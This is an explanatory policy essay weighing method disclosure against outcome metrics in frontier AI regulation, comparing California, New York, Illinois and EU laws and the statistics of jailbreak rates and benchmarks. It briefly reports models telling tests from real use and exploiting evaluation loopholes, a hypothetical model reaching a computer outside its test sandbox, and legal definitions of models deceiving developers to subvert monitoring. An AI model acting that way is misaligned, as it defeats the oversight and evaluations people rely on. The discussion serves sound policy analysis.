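# Should AI oversight require disclosure of testing methods rather than outcome metrics?

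## The three kinds of information a regulator can ask for

Governments, auditors and other outsiders who oversee AI companies rely on disclosure for much of their work, because the company that trains a model usually knows far more about it than anyone else does. A legislature writing a disclosure law can require companies to report how they test their models, what numbers the tests produced, or what went wrong once people were using the models. Regulators of food, pollution and finance have made similar choices for decades, and much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from them.

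The debate mostly concerns frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Several US laws instead use a threshold of computing power, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. General-purpose systems are awkward to regulate because no one test covers everything the same model may do, such as writing software, summarising medical notes and keeping a lonely person company.

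### How developers test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models' scores. Others need human subjects, such as uplift studies, in which researchers measure how much a model helps by comparing people who do a task with it to people who have only another resource, such as the internet.

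In red-teaming, which is less orderly, people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material its safeguards should block. Companies publish some of this work in model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training data, benchmark performance and safety features. They also publish frontier AI frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

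### Methods, test results and incidents

A company that wants to know whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon can recruit novices, give half of them access to the model, and have everyone attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task.

Method disclosure means telling a regulator, an auditor or the public how the company designed, ran and scored that test and what it did with the result. It would cover who the novices were, how long they worked and what the comparison group could use. It would also cover elicitation, which is the effort staff put into getting the model's best performance, and what result would have held back the release. The test result is the final number, perhaps the share of steps each group completed. An incident report is an account sent to an authority about a harmful or dangerous event involving the model, such as a user getting that kind of help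 from the released product.

People use the word "outcome" for both test results, such as benchmark scores, and incidents in the world. A developer can raise a score without changing what happens outside the test, and scores and incidents can diverge even when nobody cheats. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. An outcome metric is any number that a company reports as a measure of safety, so it is always necessary to check whether it counts answers in a test or events outside it. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the European Union's AI Act makes evaluating models and reporting serious incidents separate obligations.

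### Disclosing a method, having one, using a prescribed one

A law can attach three different duties to testing methods, and arguments about "transparency" tend to run them together.

A duty to disclose requires a company to describe whatever testing it did, so a company that did almost none can comply by saying so. A duty to have a method requires the company to test but lets it choose how, and the public may learn nothing about the method. For example, the Massachusetts pollution-prevention law requires firms to write plans for cutting their use of toxic chemicals but keeps those plans confidential. A duty to use a prescribed method removes the company's choice. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities using a protocol the regulator names. They contrast this with a general principle, such as that frontier systems should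 be "safe and secure".

They say specific rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and probably moving towards rules over time. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them in detail. If that is right, disclosure has to come early, because nobody can judge practices without seeing them.

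### Planning, acting and output

The usual way of sorting such duties comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, by specifying equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output, by setting a standard, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and letting the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to analyse its own risks, choose its own controls, monitor them and keep records. For AI, a compulsory test protocol would be technology-based, a ceiling on the rate at which jailbreaks succeed would be performance-based, and a duty to write and follow a frontier framework would be management-based.

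They argue that the right type for an industry depends on how easily its outputs can be measured and how varied and changeable its firms are. Performance standards are workable if the regulator can cheaply and accurately measure outputs, or something that tracks them closely. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a good technical rule and apply it to all of them. Management-based regulation has its strongest theoretical justification where outputs are hard to measure and firms are varied or fast-changing. Even there, it helps only if the regulator can get firms to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out.

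Coglianese and Lazer analyze that proviso with a small model, in which Cp is the firm's planning cost, M is the payoff from carrying out the plan, and E(M) is the payoff the firm expects before planning.

- If E(M) exceeds Cp and M turns out positive, the firm will plan and follow through without any law.
- If E(M) is below Cp but M would be positive, the regulator need only compel planning, because the firm will like what it finds.
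- If E(M) exceeds Cp but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then has to be pushed to act.
- If E(M) is below Cp and M is negative, the regulator must enforce both planning and action. Coglianese and Lazer think this case is probably the most common.

In their numerical example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, so E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. By the same logic, an AI developer that must delay a release whenever it finds a dangerous capability has a reason to search less hard. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to act on findings needs, at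 a minimum, some requirement that makes the planning transparent. This is about the best theoretical argument for method disclosure.

### Why Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI

The law professor Cary Coglianese later applied the scheme to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025). They base their argument on the variety of models' designs, the countless ways people use them, and the very different problems those uses create. They imagine a restaurant that installs a model to take orders. A performance standard for order-taking might work well enough at first, but if the restaurant let the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies, the standard wouldn't cover those answers, because it covers only the problems that somebody specified in advance. Detailed design rules would work less well still, because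 the regulator would have to know how to build the models.

Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* calls for a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. The firm documents what its system is for, lists the ways it could fail, follows internal procedures for reducing the risks, and opens its records to regulators or outside auditors. Red-teaming is one possible requirement, along with staff training, monitoring and documentation. The paper makes an exception for narrow products such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can face the same performance test as any other brakes.

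They are less enthusiastic about disclosure on its own. "Performance disclosure", their name for a duty to publish test results without having to reach any particular level, is also difficult because somebody must first define the problem and the measure. They also suspect that model cards, which are full of technical detail that ordinary consumers struggle to use, may be more useful to managers and auditors. Coglianese had already argued, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that regulators writing a disclosure rule are unlikely to find a single outcome metric for all algorithms and uses. But a firm that manages its risks will generate some common types of information that it could disclose.

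Most of this concerns AI in general, from hiring software to self-driving cars, and applies somewhat less well to frontier models. Frontier developers are few, and their models resemble one another more than a cancer detector resembles a chatbot, so they look easier to regulate uniformly than Coglianese and Crum's argument suggests. But Coglianese and Lazer's test also requires the technology to be stable, and frontier AI clearly isn't.

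Method disclosure is only one piece of management-based regulation, which also requires a firm to analyse hazards, choose and use controls, check whether they work, fix what fails, document all of this and submit to inspection, with penalties for failing at any step. Disclosure only gives an outsider some of the records. Coglianese and Lazer call disclosure rules "elementary forms" of management-based regulation only when the rules are meant to make managers more aware of how their firm affects the public. When the purpose is simply to inform people, they treat disclosure as a goal that a regulator might pursue through any of the three types of rule.

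Evidence that the package works therefore does not show that one part of it would work alone. If illness fell after food plants had to adopt hazard plans, the cause might have been the analysis, the new controls or the inspections. If Massachusetts firms cut their use of toxic chemicals, publication of their plans cannot explain it, because the plans were confidential. The evidence for the package is also limited. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the package's results were unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to make it the mainstay of environmental protection.

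### Four hard cases

A jailbreak success rate is the fraction of attacks that a grader, human or automated, judges to have worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how little this fraction conveys on its own. One published comparison scored one attack method on a single output per harmful request and its rival on the best of 392. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

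Graders also introduce error. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the tester should expect to report a rate of tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues consider two equally safe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected rates still differ, at 0.46 and 0.60, because t and f are 0.76 and 0.16 for one system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. A jailbreak rate is an outcome metric, but a law that requires one without specifying the number of attempts and the grader leaves the quantity undefined.

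Although it comes from real use, a count of blocked requests records how often a safeguard was triggered, not how much harm occurred or how a system performed on a test. Suppose a company reports 50,000 blocked requests this month, up from 20,000 last month. There may be more attackers, the filter may have improved, or it may have started blocking harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework. The count can't serve as a measure of safety without the number of dangerous requests that got through.

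A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an engineer might notice that a model under evaluation has reached a computer outside its test environment, and stop the run before anyone is hurt. Bengio and colleagues define incident reporting to cover cases where a system failed or somebody misused it "in a potentially harmful way", during development as well as deployment. Under that definition, the near miss is an incident even though it happened during a test. A law that covers only injuries or losses would leave it out.

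The statement "we red-teamed for 200 hours" measures effort, though it resembles method disclosure because it describes something the company did. A reader cannot learn from it who the testers were, what access they had, what they tried, what counted as a failure or whether anyone changed the model afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer think evidence of effort may be enough where firms would willingly carry out whatever their planning recommends, since the regulator then needs to know only that they looked properly. Where firms would rather not act on what they find, a count of hours is no better than any other number, because a company can easily increase it. Red-teaming is also hard to quantify because much of it aims, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, to show that some failure is possible rather than to measure how often it occurs.

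### Gaming, auditability and risk reduction

Any disclosure rule, whatever it covers, faces three questions.

Gaming means improving a reported figure or document without reducing the risk it represents. It ranges from fabrication to milder conduct, such as tuning a model for the tests that a regulator reads. Documents can be gamed as well as figures. For example, a company can hire better writers for its safety framework and change nothing in its laboratory.

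Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish whether a disclosure is true and adequate. Confirming that a disclosure is true does not establish that it is adequate. For example, an auditor may confirm from computer logs that a company ran exactly the evaluation it described, but still not know whether that evaluation would have caught the danger.

The purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so a rule reduces risk if it makes harmful events rarer or milder. Coglianese and Lazer use "effectiveness" in much the same sense, to mean a rule's impact on the social goal it serves, and they set aside whether the benefit is worth the cost. A rule can be hard to game and easy to audit but still not reduce risk, if companies truthfully disclose sound methods and nobody inside or outside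 them acts differently as a result.

### The two arguments

Both sides of the debate rely on several separate claims. The claims on one side do not rule out those on the other, so a reader may accept some of each.

The argument for basing disclosure on methods runs as follows.

1. Nobody can read a test score without knowing how the tester produced it. The same rate may describe a model that resisted one attempt or a model that resisted hundreds.
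2. Incident counts reveal little about rare disasters. The events that legislators fear most may never have happened, and a count of zero fits a safe model and a lucky one equally well.
3. Companies can game numbers more easily than they can game an account of their work. Coglianese and Crum warn that a firm may find ways to score well on the required tests while doing less about the real problem.
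4. Outsiders can check a method. An auditor can read the protocol, question the staff who ran it and repeat part of the work.
5. Making companies plan and document their safety work reduces harm. Compulsory analysis, as Coglianese and Lazer describe the mechanism, confronts a firm with risks that it would not otherwise have paid to study.
6. A disclosure law should therefore rest on methods.

The argument for basing it on outcomes has fewer steps.

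1. Harm is what matters. Rules of every type exist to change what firms do to the public, so the law should follow that effect as directly as it can.
2. Methods can become ritual. Coglianese fears that even firms which begin in earnest may come to treat assessments and audits as "rote paperwork exercises".
3. Outcomes leave room to innovate. A company that answers only for results can drop a poor test for a better one, whereas a company that answers for its methods has reason to keep the ones its regulator already recognises.
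4. Published methods give too much away. Competitors get the benefit of expensive research, and attackers learn what the developer tried and can work out what it missed.
5. A disclosure law should therefore rest on outcomes.

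## What current laws make AI companies disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act puts similar duties on developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. All four laws require some information about methods, results and incidents, so none of the legislatures has chosen one kind over the others. The laws differ mainly in how much detail about testing they require and who gets to read it.

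The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, is the earliest of the state laws and has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, in the form set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Most of the wording in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, comes from the other two. All three use the 10^26 threshold and put most of their duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

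They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would exclude a chatbot that harmed lonely users one at a time, even if it harmed many of them.

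The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 states developers' duties in general terms, and developers can meet them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter specifies what developers should send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

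For the largest developers, the duties are as follows.

| Law | Methods | Results | Incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (from January 1, 2026) | Framework on the company's website, reviewed yearly | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results, by the time of release; summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To the same office within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
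| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Framework on the website, "in detail", reviewed yearly | As in California, with internal-use summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | To that office within 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Framework on the website from January 1, 2028, reviewed yearly | As in California, but machine-readable, with internal-use summaries to the state emergency management agency | To that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
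| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable from August 2, 2026) | Framework, and a Model Report for each model, to the AI Office | Full evaluation results in the Model Report, normally by the time of release | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The American penalties are small relative to revenue, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company over the $500 million line. Under the European ceiling set out in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The main penalty clauses in the three states apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

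Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duties begin. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with only the audits delayed until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework requirement also begins in 2028. The statute supports that reading, because its framework section opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, but it covers ownership and contact details, not testing. The statute sets no separate start date for transparency reports and incident reports, so those duties begin when the Act takes effect.

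In 2027, the transparency report will have to summarise assessments that the company conducted under its framework, but Illinois won't yet require the company to have a framework. This probably matters little in practice, because California already requires one.

### How much a developer must say about its tests

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, that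 the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

On that reading, a developer could admit to doing very little about one of the topics and still comply. But breaking a commitment it has made in its framework is a violation. SB 53 therefore requires a developer both to disclose its method and to follow it, so a developer that commits to less has fewer ways to violate the law.

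When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish "summaries" of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its framework. The statute doesn't say how long or specific a summary must be. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basics such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, wrongly states that all frontier developers must publish the risk summaries.

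New York's law lists the same topics, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This wording is stronger, though the Act doesn't define how much detail is enough. Illinois uses California's weaker wording, "describes how" and "approaches", although DLA Piper observes that Illinois generally took the more robust version where California and New York differed.

Suppose a company has run the novice study described earlier, on whether its model helps people make a biological weapon. In California, the company would have to address in its framework how it sets and assesses its threshold for biological risk, and summarise the study and its result in its transparency report. The summary might need only two sentences, stating that the company tested whether the model helped novices and that the help fell below its threshold. The statute doesn't require the company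 to disclose how many novices took part, how long they worked or how much effort its staff put into elicitation.

The EU's Code of Practice would require much more. In a Model Report, the developer must give all the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and explain what tasks it set, how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must compare the scores with a human baseline where one exists. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Finally, the developer must justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

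Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send the Model Report to the AI Office and must publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish information about a new model, with some redactions allowed, but they may publish very little. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer that hasn't signed it must show compliance with the AI Act some other way. The Act still requires that developer to document its evaluation strategies in detail, including its criteria, metrics and results, and to give the documentation to the AI Office on request.

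### What California and New York took out

Both states considered stronger duties. California's SB 53, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The report on each new model would have had to give the results of any risk assessment, including those by contractors. It would also have had to state how much access the contractors had before release and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could disclose. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

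By September most of this had gone. The results survived as summaries, and the questions about outside testers shrank to "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns", and lists several other cuts:

- Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.
- They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
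- They made assessments of internal use confidential, where the earlier text would have had companies publish them.

SB 53 no longer explicitly requires developers to describe their testing procedures, but they must still describe how they assess their thresholds and summarise what they found. The Future of Privacy Forum says in its explainer that the final law removed "testing disclosure requirements", comparing it with SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The committee's two analyses show that the explicit duty was still in SB 53 in July 2025, so it was removed after that bill was introduced.

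The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), as introduced in March of that year, went further in one respect by requiring developers to record the specific tests they used and the results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years, but did not have to publish them. The bill also required a yearly audit and gave the auditor access to any unredacted materials needed for the audit, so at least one outsider could have read the records.

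The version of the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) that the legislature passed in June still required companies to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, but it dropped the audit. State officials could ask to see a company's safety protocol nearly unredacted, but no clause expressly gave them or anyone else access to the test records. It is unclear how useful those records would have been if no one read them, although they would at least have existed if investigators needed them after an accident.

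Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that replaced its main article with text close to California's. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendments removed the duty to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate a company's tests, and neither California nor Illinois has such a duty. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

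Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that the most significant loss was a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would have limited what companies could do, while the replication duty covered only what they had to write down. But the replication duty was probably the bigger loss for anyone trying to judge a developer's tests.

### Which incidents developers must report

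The three state laws count the same four events as a "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is a loss of control over a model, resulting in death or bodily injury. The third is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if that "results in death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

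Three of the four definitions require that somebody has already suffered harm. If a criminal group stole a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until it had led to an injury, perhaps many months later. The July version of SB 53 would have covered the theft as soon as it happened, because it included any unauthorised access to weights. Early versions of RAISE also covered theft, a model's escape or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

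The narrower definitions also leave out many near misses, such as the earlier example of the model that got out of its test environment. The early RAISE texts would probably have required the developer to report that incident. The enacted laws require a report only if the model deceived the developer in the way described above, so they would not cover a model that got out through a badly configured network without deceiving anybody.

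The AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, but it covers a broader set of harms: death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other serious harms. Its cybersecurity category includes the theft of model weights, so a developer following the code would report such a theft even if no one had been injured.

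California, New York and Illinois exempt companies' incident reports from public-records requests, and officials will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year. The first of these annual summaries is due from January 1, 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

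### The AI Office's first requests for information

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order developers to correct problems or reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini. Its power to demand information comes from Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 91*). None of the three state laws gives an agency the right to run its own tests.

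The EU's AI Office used its power to request information on August 24. Masha Borak (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models, and that the requests followed several hacking incidents involving leading developers' models. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests also covered copyright.

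Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Article 55 covers evaluations, so questions about testing methods would most naturally belong there. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the EU authorities, had found the AI Office very cooperative before it sent the requests. The requests, which the office titled "Simple request for information", showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code of Practice or to be complying in another way.

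Besides making formal requests, the AI Office learns about testing by talking with developers. The Commission says the office has held these "technical compliance dialogues" since 2025 and that they are its first choice for assessing compliance. An official who can ask follow-up questions may learn more about a test than from a written summary, but outsiders cannot know what the official asked or how the company answered.

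### A federal bill

Congress may add a national law. On July 23, 2026, three House members from each party introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework for development and deployment. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

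The state laws already let developers meet some or all of their requirements by following federal rules. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois lets developers comply with its whole Act by following a designated federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. If a federal law covered only incident reporting and did not override the state laws, companies would still have to publish their frameworks and summaries.

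### Do these laws disclose more than intentions?

Critics object that the state laws let developers describe their plans without anyone checking them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that New York leaves outside assessment "almost entirely to developer discretion". A company has to describe how it uses third parties, but doesn't have to use any. The post adds that the office receiving the reports lacks the necessary expertise. Illinois partly answers the objection by requiring yearly audits from 2028, although the auditor will check whether the company complied with the law and followed a framework the company itself wrote.

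All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In July 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee, told Bloomberg Law that developers will define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them" (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

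It is difficult to find out when companies haven't complied. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, and staff who worked on a test are the most likely to know that the published account of it is wrong. The RAISE Act has no such protection. Both states also protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Violations are still harder to identify when a company's framework is vague, because it contains few commitments.

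Some defenders say the laws reveal more about testing than the texts guarantee. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that SB 53 "forces companies to be transparent about how they measure these risks", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He also said that Anthropic already did this. His description fits the July text better than the law as enacted. For a company that already publishes this information, the law changes little at first but makes it harder to stop later. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

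A more modest defence is that disclosure builds the evidence for later rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and SB 53's findings refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment". This fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to start with broad principles and probably make the rules more specific over time. A legislature might accept thin disclosures for now because officials who have read several companies' frameworks should be better able to say what a good one contains.

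How well these disclosure laws work will depend on whether the disclosures are comparable and whether regulators can ask for better ones. Companies can summarise the same kind of test quite differently. Illinois requires summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to collect but no more detailed. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's law every year, but it can only recommend changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers. New York's office can adopt rules itself, and the Act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask for more detail about testing without new legislation.

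## Why a test score cannot be read without its method

New York's office can ask companies for more detail about their tests, but it has to know which details change the meaning of a score. Even the answer format can change it. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark on which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version where the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version where the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the first version may have been too easy to tell the models apart. Anyone who saw only the first pair of scores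 would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1.

### Choices that raise or lower a score

Elicitation is probably the most important choice, because a model that testers haven't pushed hard enough can look just like a safe one. Reed and colleagues list several things that can change a benchmark result, including the prompt, the way testers sample answers, the computing power used for each answer and the scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A high score usually shows that the model can do the task, but how convincing a low score is depends on how hard testers tried to get the model to succeed.

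Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the conditions mattered in a test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic first gave its models two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. It then repeated the test with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, and earlier models improved on most. Because Anthropic changed three things at once, the results don't show how much each one helped.

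More effort doesn't always raise a score. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 that the model did best on one benchmark at "max effort", then corrected this to "high effort" two days later.

Developers also choose which version of a model to test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions that have none. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the product, while testing with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could get after finding a jailbreak or stealing the weights. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model seem less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

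The test itself may change between reports. In 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its version of the VCT to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't think these differences matter for its risk assessment, which is reasonable because human experts averaged only 0.221. The scores are good evidence that both models beat the experts, but they don't reliably show which model is better. OpenAI (2026) likewise updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and put the new results in an appendix.

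Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic has said that the automatic grader in one of its DNA design tests may reject approaches that could work and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. Small samples add uncertainty. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons. If those questions were a random sample of everything worth asking, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

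A human comparison group helps readers interpret a score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had, so readers also need to know how the comparison was made.

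Finally, a score only supports a decision if there is a threshold to compare it with. Developers often state their thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and no benchmark score translates directly into "many". Thresholds can also change, so a reader needs to know when the company set a threshold as well as what it was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

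### What repeated attempts and clean records show

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts at a dangerous task. If attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A company could truthfully report either figure.

The better figure depends on how the model would be misused. A hacker can run each piece of attack code to see whether it works, so one success in ten tries is enough, and 65% describes the danger better. Someone following laboratory instructions may spend weeks before learning that the instructions were wrong, so 10% is closer.

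The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. A model might score 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Extra attempts would then leave its score at 10%. A reader can distinguish these cases only if the company reports the model's results on each task as well as the average.

Suppose red-teamers attack a model 100 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the model failed at that rate against 10,000 similar attacks after release, about 300 of them would succeed.

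For larger tests with no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts to bring it down to one in a thousand. If the grader catches only 80% of real failures, the limit after 100 clean attempts rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

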